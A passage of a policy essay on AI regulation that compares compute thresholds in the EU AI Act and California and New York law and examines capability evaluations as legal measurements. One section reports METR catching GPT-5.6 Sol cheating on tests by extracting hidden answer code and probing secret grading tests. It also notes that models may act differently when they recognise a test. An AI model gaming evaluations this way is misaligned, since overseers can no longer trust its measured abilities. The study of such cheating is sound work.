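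The AI Act has two compute cut-offs. The lower one helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission thought it impractical to list those tasks, so it generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech exceeds the cut-off but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one thing. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

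Article 51 sets the higher cut-off. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of freely available open-source models above this cut-off lose their exemption from some of the ordinary duties.

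These obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

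A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. Developers reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the run starts and to keep tracking it once the run is under way. The duty to notify can therefore begin months before there is a finished model to test.

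The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than the provider of one trained with 5 × 10^26. Arguing that the model has good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

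The presumption works much like the one in American merger law. But a merging company can make its case to a judge before the government can block the deal, whereas an AI provider first has to persuade the regulator that enforces the law.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed 60 people to this panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

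Rebuttal probably corrects errors more reliably than designation does. A provider whose harmless model is above the threshold knows about the error, has the evidence and wants relief. But providers have no duty to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so an official or a panel member has to notice it before it can be designated.

### California and New York

The American figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called this number arbitrary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already begun to use the number in their own bills.

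California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year face stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

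New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to the Californian law. The Act uses the same compute and revenue figures for its main duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Cut-off | Where | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| **10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video** | EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
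| **10^25 FLOP** | EU | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| **10^26 FLOP** | California | A report on each new model, and incident reports |
| **10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue** | California | Those duties, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| **10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue** | New York, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

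The revenue test protects small companies from expensive paperwork, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train the same model as a large technology company and have lighter duties.

California's threshold is also more rigid than the EU's. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations can't avoid the law by proving that the model is weak, and the state can't designate a dangerous model below the threshold. This makes it easier to predict whether the law applies, but only the legislature can correct a mistake. From 2027, a state agency has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

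### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Matteo Pistillo and co-authors) defend using compute to find models that deserve scrutiny. They argue that regulators can measure compute, that developers know it before training ends, and that it is hard to circumvent. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

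Knowing the training compute early is the most distinctive of these advantages. If a law requires a developer to secure a model against theft, that duty should start before the model exists.

A developer can easily avoid a compute threshold if its model would only slightly exceed it. The developer in the earlier example could cut its training data by about 2%, from 17 trillion tokens to 16.6 trillion, and come in at 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP. This avoidance does little harm, because the model would be almost the same as one just above the threshold and far weaker than the leading models. But a developer that wanted to compete with models trained on 10^27 FLOP while using less than 10^25 would have to give up more than 99% of the compute or find a substitute for it.

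The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, raises a concern about the AI Act as a whole, that compute may be neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying a risky model (CERRE 2025). This would be a serious objection to banning every model above 10^25 FLOP, but it is less serious for a threshold that mainly requires developers to notify a regulator and investigate further. Such a threshold can tolerate many false alarms if each is only a small burden, though the European duties involve much more than filling in a form. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that compute may be most useful as an initial way to pick out models for closer evaluation.

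### The case against compute

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) was an influential early argument against these cut-offs. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) beat Falcon 180B (2023).

Falcon had over 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama, the better model, therefore used about a fifth as much compute. That is still a large improvement in a year, and it supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

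Both models were well below the EU cut-off, so this example doesn't show that the law would have missed a dangerous model. Later developments are more worrying, because companies found ways to improve models while barely changing the result of the original formula. Epoch AI, a research organisation, described several of these methods in a 2025 article co-written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Google has an interest in the outcome because the laws apply to its models, but most of the evidence concerns other companies' models and readers can check it.

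When the EU drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since greatly expanded reasoning training, which improves some abilities far more per unit of compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its o1 model scored 77%. Epoch AI believes o1 is GPT-4o with extra reasoning training. That training probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

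This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the training, because o1 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Such reasoning is a problem for the cut-off too, because it may make an answer much better without changing the model's training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens and 10^16 to write 50,000. Software that lets a model search the web or run code can also make it more capable without further training.

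The EU's rule on modified models can miss large improvements made through reasoning training. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning training to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. An outside company could improve another developer's model by as much and stay below the one-third threshold.

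Total training compute will partly reflect the growth of reasoning training without any change to the measure. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it becomes a large part of the compute developers use, it will also become a large part of the total they report. But a FLOP of reasoning training would still count the same as a FLOP of pre-training, even if it improved the model's abilities far more.

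Distillation is a more direct way around the cut-off. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. In an early demonstration, the student DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Meta used the technique for the smaller Llama 4 models.

Suppose a teacher model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The student model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, so whether the student crosses the threshold depends on whether the total includes the compute the teacher uses to process those 15 trillion tokens and give the student something to imitate. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which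 would put the student over the threshold. The Commission's general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities suggests that this compute should be included, but the guidelines don't settle the point explicitly. The surveyors in *Cooper* disagreed in the same way about whether to count a wardrobe as part of a bedroom.

Legislators can write rules that cover distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. California's law covers some of these cases differently, because it applies to developers as well as models. A company that has trained a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it releases only the student. This doesn't cover cases where a different company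 trains the student.

### Whether to raise or lower the line

Each year's new models just above a fixed compute cut-off are further behind the leading models, because developers keep using more compute to train their largest ones. They are also more capable in absolute terms than earlier models at that level, because developers learn to achieve more with the same compute.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described training runs of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the frontier. Outside estimates are about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, so the EU's threshold was just below some of the best-known models of the time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued from mid-2024 to the end of 2026, compute grew 32-fold, and the frontier is now between 3 × 10^26 and 3 ×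 10^27 FLOP, above both the European and the American thresholds.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. A regulator worried about that ability would have to lower the compute threshold every year to keep covering models that have it.

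The right correction to the compute threshold therefore depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover the leading models, the threshold should rise. If it is meant to cover any model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime. People can agree on every technical trend in AI and still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, whereas all the explanations for the new survey results on aircraft noise pointed towards a stricter limit for the same level of annoyance.

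The wording of the AI Act favours raising the compute threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this isn't a fixed level. A model that was among the leaders in 2024 can therefore stop qualifying in 2027 without becoming less capable. But the risks the Act mentions, such as harm to public health and security, don't disappear because a better model has come out. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models, so it is probably better to designate the few dangerous small models individually.

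Political pressure to raise the threshold has lasted for over a year. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended 10^26 and a periodic review. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

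The cut-off is still 10^25 in the version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments the EU made to other parts of the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of EU legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the cut-off "to reflect the state of the art", but sets no date or formula.

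Keeping the old threshold leaves the law less predictable than it seems. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP knows that the presumption applies, but has to guess whether the Commission will accept that its model is no longer among the most advanced. If dozens of providers make this argument, the Commission will have to decide the same question for each of them. By Kaplow's reasoning, it would then cost less to settle the question in advance with a rule.

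### How many models will cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates past growth to estimate how many publicly released models will exceed each cut-off.

| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| **Above 10^26 FLOP** | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025, about one in fifteen of the models above the EU threshold was also above the US threshold. By the end of 2028, the share could be about half. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would therefore help for a few years before the same complaints returned.

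These are forecasts of the number of models. The number of affected companies should grow more slowly, because one developer may release several models and reuse much of its safety work. The intervals are wide partly because it is uncertain how long developers can keep increasing their spending and how many will train large models instead of distilling small ones.

A legislature could keep the number of covered models steadier by tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. That would fit the EU's definition, which also compares models with the leaders. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which rivals often keep secret. A timetable of increases would be easier to plan around. The law could raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25 in one year and to 10^26 two years later, as the bank output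 floor rises in announced steps. If compute stopped growing, though, the timetable would release models from the law for no good reason.

### Who checks the figure

All these laws rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. *Data-Centric AI Governance* noted in 2024 that most well-known commercial models had no published figure, so outsiders had to estimate it.

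Developers estimating training compute have less room to choose a convenient answer than banks estimating the probability of a default. A developer can't honestly report 10^27 FLOP as 10^25 by adjusting its assumptions. Near the threshold it has more choice, since it can pick the estimation method, use the 30% margin and decide how to treat doubtful items such as the teacher model's compute in distillation. A company might also never calculate the total. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found a similar weakness in New York City's earlier AI law, which left employers to decide whether it applied to them.

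An official who doubts the result of a plume model can rerun it. Repeating a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the 10,000 chips from the earlier example for more than nine months, but the official can check the compute total from records of the number of chips, the hours they ran and the amount of training data. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company also has a bill for them. Compute can therefore be a legible metric, but only if the law gives the regulator access to those records.

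## Capability evaluations as legal measurements

A court can use records of chips and hours to determine how much compute a developer used, but not whether the finished model could help someone break into a power station. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under a stated set-up. Its result is more directly related to potential harm than training compute is, but it depends on many more choices.

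### How an evaluation works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Evaluators can't let the model attack a real power station, so they write 50 tasks that resemble parts of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or stealing a password from a practice network. They also choose a harness, which is the software, tools and budget they give the model. The software might let the model run commands, read the results and keep notes. The budget limits how much the model can write, how long it can run and how many times it can try.

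Next, the evaluators score the attempts. Some tasks have a clear sign of success, such as a secret code that the model can find only by getting into the practice network. For others, a person or another AI model grades the answer. Finally, somebody has to infer the risk from the score. A score of 40% does not mean a 40% chance of a successful attack, because real networks have staff who may notice an intruder, and most people who could use the model don't want to attack anything.

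Each of these choices can change the result. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks on a single try, so it solves about 20. If the evaluators allow five tries and count a task as solved if any try works, it solves about 46, because it fails all five tries at a task only about 8% of the time. The five-try score is more useful for predicting the results of an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-try score is more useful if defenders lock the attacker out after one failure.

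An evaluation is more direct than a simulation in one respect, because evaluators run the actual AI model instead of calculating how it would behave. But they run it in an artificial setting and have to assume that success there predicts success in the real world. For catastrophic attacks, nobody can safely check that assumption in the way that researchers check a plume model by releasing a harmless gas.

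Capability evaluations measure what a legal threshold is meant to capture more closely than compute does, but their results depend more on who runs them. An engineer who runs AERMOD gets the program and many of the inputs from the EPA. AI evaluators usually choose the tasks, harness, budget and scoring themselves, and two competent teams could easily choose differently.

### Where evaluations already have legal effect

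The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. According to Mondaq, the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

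The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, requires providers that sign the Code to define tiers for four kinds of risk: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the provider can't continue to develop, release or use the model until it has fixed the problem. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or recall the model, and then assess the risk again.

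The Code doesn't specify where any tier should begin. One provider could start its top cyber tier at attacks that take an expert a week, and another at attacks that take a team a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept but must set their criteria beforehand, so they can't become more tolerant as a release date approaches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) likewise argues that tiers force people to decide how much risk they will accept and provide definite triggers for stronger precautions.

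A provider can revise its framework, which weakens this commitment. If it disliked a test result, it could redefine the tier, but it would have to record how and why it made the change and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days.

Benchmark scores have a more definite role in deciding exemptions. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other reason to think it more dangerous. If the earlier model scored 60% on a general test and 35% on a cyber test, a new model scoring 58% and 34% could qualify, but one scoring 58% and 50% probably could not.

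Comparing two models in this way requires less accuracy than placing one in a tier. If the same harness understates both models by ten points, the difference between them is still correct. The Code uses a similar comparison for security, under which a provider needn't protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one anybody can download.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) leaves even more to developers. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk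 assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

A developer that promises a test and doesn't run it breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep thresholds vague, since vague promises are harder to break. A developer can also loosen a threshold and wait up to 30 days before publishing the change and a justification. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds. The final law's section on transparency reports requires summaries of the test results instead.

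Developers' own levels also depend partly on judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level. In June, in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Tests can inform such a decision, but someone must still decide how much help with existing weapons would count as the ability to make new ones.

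### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR tries to express AI models' ability in a unit that people outside the field can understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

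Suppose a model completes 84% of 15-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the model can work for four hours. It might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. On the same curve, its 80% time horizon is only about 25 minutes, so a law that used time horizons would have to specify the success rate.

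In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work.

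METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways. The last column below compares each estimate with a hypothetical legal threshold of 40 hours.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| **As missing data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
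| **As success** | over 270 hours | – | Above |

All three estimates come from the same attempts by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved every task it cheated on, which is probably too generous. If METR detected all the cheating, the time horizon for honest work should lie between the two estimates. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

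How a law should treat cheating on an evaluation depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to know whether a model could replace a team of AI researchers, cheating should count against it, because a researcher who copies the answer hasn't discovered anything. If they are worried about hacking, breaking into the marking system is evidence of the ability they fear, though it would still be odd to convert that evidence into hours of software work.

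The scoring rule also affects incentives, because a developer facing a legal cut-off would prefer a lower score. If the law treats cheating as failure, a developer whose model cheats often gets a lower score and has less reason to correct the behaviour. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes them has some influence over the result. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

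METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its own measurement was too uncertain. This is a reasonable way to form an expert opinion, but in a legal dispute the other side could ask why these scores deserved more weight than an estimate of 270 hours.

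### Allowing for measurement error

A law that counted cheating as failure would still have to deal with the interval of 5 to 40 hours. Regulators of scales, speed cameras and laboratory tests have long had the same problem with narrower intervals. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the OIML, an intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, calls for a decision rule that states in advance how measurement uncertainty will affect whether something is accepted or rejected.

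Under the simplest decision rule, the authority compares the reading with the legal limit and ignores the uncertainty. The chance of a mistake can then be as high as 50% near the limit. Alternatively, the authority can leave a gap, known as a guard band, between the limit and the reading at which it acts.

A guard band can protect either party. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police use a radar gun whose readings have a standard uncertainty of 2%. To protect drivers by being 99.9% sure that they were speeding, the police should issue tickets only for readings of at least 100 ÷ (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A laboratory that checks bridge components would put the guard band on the other side of the limit and reject parts that measure only just within it. If the guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, an accepted part has at most a 2.3% chance of being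 outside the limit.

The table below applies these rules to METR's estimate of 11.3 hours at different cut-offs. The "cautious" rule treats a model as below the cut-off only if the whole interval is below it, and the "lenient" rule treats a model as above the cut-off only if the whole interval is above it.

| Imaginary cut-off | Estimate alone | Cautious rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 hours** | Below | Only just below | Below |
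| **20 hours** | Below | Above | Below |
| **8 hours** | Above | Above | Below |
| **4 hours** | Above | Above | Above |

With a cut-off of 8 or 20 hours, the decision rule determines the outcome, so a law that specified only the number of hours would be incomplete. Where a missed danger does much more harm than a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the harmful plants, the cautious rule is better. The Code of Practice is closer to the cautious rule, because it requires providers to add a safety margin for uncertainties such as evaluations that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

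The radar gun's guard band is 7 km/h, but a guard band for time horizons would have to be very wide. The top of METR's interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If the interval always had the same proportions, a model would pass a 40-hour cut-off under the cautious rule only if it measured 11.3 hours or less. Under the lenient rule, the regulator could act only if the model measured at least 90 hours. That is far longer than any task in METR's set, so the measurement would depend on extending the curve well past the data.

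METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was less uncertain. METR put its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating counts as failure and nearly 900 times when METR leaves the cheating out. METR may be able to narrow the range for stronger models by adding longer tasks, but it would then have to find out how long those tasks take people.

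The OIML guide's method also requires the quantity to have "an essentially unique true value", a condition that capability evaluations don't always meet. A car has only one speed when the radar hits it, and the uncertainty is about how close the reading is to that speed. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes instead from disagreement about what to measure. A guard band can't resolve that disagreement, so a legislature would need to define the tasks, harness and scoring before it could sensibly choose a margin.

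### Harnesses

The harness alone can change a score by more than most legal margins would allow for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model came out. Astra got 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working notes and history. If a law had set a cut-off between 63% and 99%, the choice of harness would have decided which side Astra was on.

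The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models can use the same harness. A regulator who wants to know what people could do with Astra should give more weight to the 99.9%, at least if users can get the same features. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but the same problem would arise in a test of hacking or weapons design.

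The Code of Practice supports using the stronger harness. It requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and to match the software and tools that users are likely to have. This makes evaluations more accurate but somewhat less consistent, because evaluators have to guess what a determined attacker would build. A model can also move into a higher tier after its release, without changing, if somebody writes better software around it.

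### Faulty and outgrown tests

Even when evaluators agree on the harness and scoring, mistakes in the test can make the result wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could lose marks on about one in six of the 500 problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up. These errors may partly cancel out, as Waldram hoped his would, but evaluators cannot assume that they do so equally for every model.

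FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar flaw. Epoch AI's June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in the set. This is ordinary maintenance for researchers, but under a law with a fixed cut-off it would be like replacing the dust monitor and keeping the number 40, because some models could cross the cut-off without becoming any more capable.

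Tests can also become too easy within a year or so. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The corrections make the two scores slightly harder to compare but can't account for much of the rise.

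A saturated test can still serve some legal purposes. A breath-testing machine that couldn't read above 0.20 could still be used to enforce a limit of 0.08. If lawmakers care about one particular ability, a test that every leading model passes still shows that they all have it, and may identify weaker models that don't. But a saturated test can't show that a model lacks some greater ability, and a provider must show this when it claims that its model hasn't reached the next tier. Saturation also undermines the Code's exemption for models that score no higher than an earlier one, because two models may both score 98% even though one is far more capable. The Code addresses this only by requiring providers to use up-to-date tests and consider other evidence.

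### How far better procedures can help

Defenders of evaluations can reply that evaluators could avoid most of this disagreement by running each test many times, agreeing on a protocol beforehand and leaving the work to people who don't gain from the result.

Repetition reduces random error. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score on a single run will usually fall within about 10 points of 50%. The average of four runs will usually be within 5 points, and the average of 25 runs within 2. The Code of Practice therefore requires providers to give evaluators enough computing power for repeated runs. But if the tasks are unrepresentative, averaging 25 runs will only give a precise measure of performance on those tasks. Repetition also would not have settled how METR should score cheating.

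An agreed protocol can remove larger differences. If everyone uses ARC Prize's standard harness, for example, the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores doesn't arise, although they may underestimate what the model can do. The Code calls for evaluations that other researchers can reproduce with the same data, code and conditions. An official who reruns AERMOD should get identical results. Researchers who rerun an AI evaluation won't, because AI models' outputs are usually partly random, but their averages over many runs should be close.

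There seems to be little direct evidence on how much protocols narrow the spread between AI evaluators' results. The banking exercises may offer a rough guide. Practice halved the spread in the standardised approach, but fixing a few settings left most of the variation in value at risk. AI evaluations are probably closer to the value-at-risk case for now, because evaluators still build much of the test themselves. A similar exercise for AI would be fairly easy to design. A regulator could give several teams the same model and the same written question, then publish how much their answers differed.

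Independent evaluators help with a different problem, bias. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check their own work, given how self-checking has gone in other industries.

Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the German bank loans support the same worry. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors who choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

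That freedom makes an audit more trustworthy but could make two audits harder to compare. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the benefit. METR published all three estimates of the time horizon, while a company that wanted to stay below a cut-off could have published only the lowest, though METR's work didn't make the time horizon less uncertain. But METR's independence was limited, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

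The Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators, but a provider can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few evaluators may qualify, since the Code expects them to have expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models. The Code also suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days.

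Even a careful evaluation may not stay accurate for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would have to name the standard harness, and a regulator could not rely on it to describe what Astra can do for people who have a different harness.

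## Whether safety evaluations should fix a legible metric

A regulator could remove much of this variation by requiring every evaluator to use the same harness, tasks and scoring rule. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. When a measurement has legal consequences, both sides need an answer they can check.
2. Evaluations don't provide one if assessors choose the tasks, harness and scoring themselves.
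3. A fixed metric with a fixed protocol does provide one.
4. The accuracy lost by fixing them costs less than the certainty gained.

If all four are true, safety evaluations with legal consequences should use a legible metric. This conclusion concerns only the measurement, so a regulator could accept it and still decline to set a cut-off.

### Whether both sides need to check the answer

Courts regularly decide questions that nobody can look up in a record, such as whether a driver was careless or whether a room has enough light for ordinary use. AI law could similarly require developers to take reasonable care and leave courts to decide afterwards who failed to do so.

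But a judgment after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Developers would have to consult the law before every release, and releases are frequent, so the rarity of catastrophes doesn't mean Kaplow's reasoning favours a vague standard here. Before a release there are no injuries or damaged buildings to examine, so an evaluation may be the main evidence of danger. A regulator who can't check it has to trust the developer, and a developer who can't check it has no good way to contest a decision against its model. The premise is convincing for decisions before release but less so for lawsuits about past harm.

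### Whether assessors could agree without a fixed protocol

Assessors can reach the same legal result without getting the same score. In *Cooper*, the surveyors calculated 52 and 95 lux for the same bedroom, both below the target of 100. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends only that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same determination. If a model can barely write a working program, every competent team will conclude that it can't hack into a power station, whatever harness they use.

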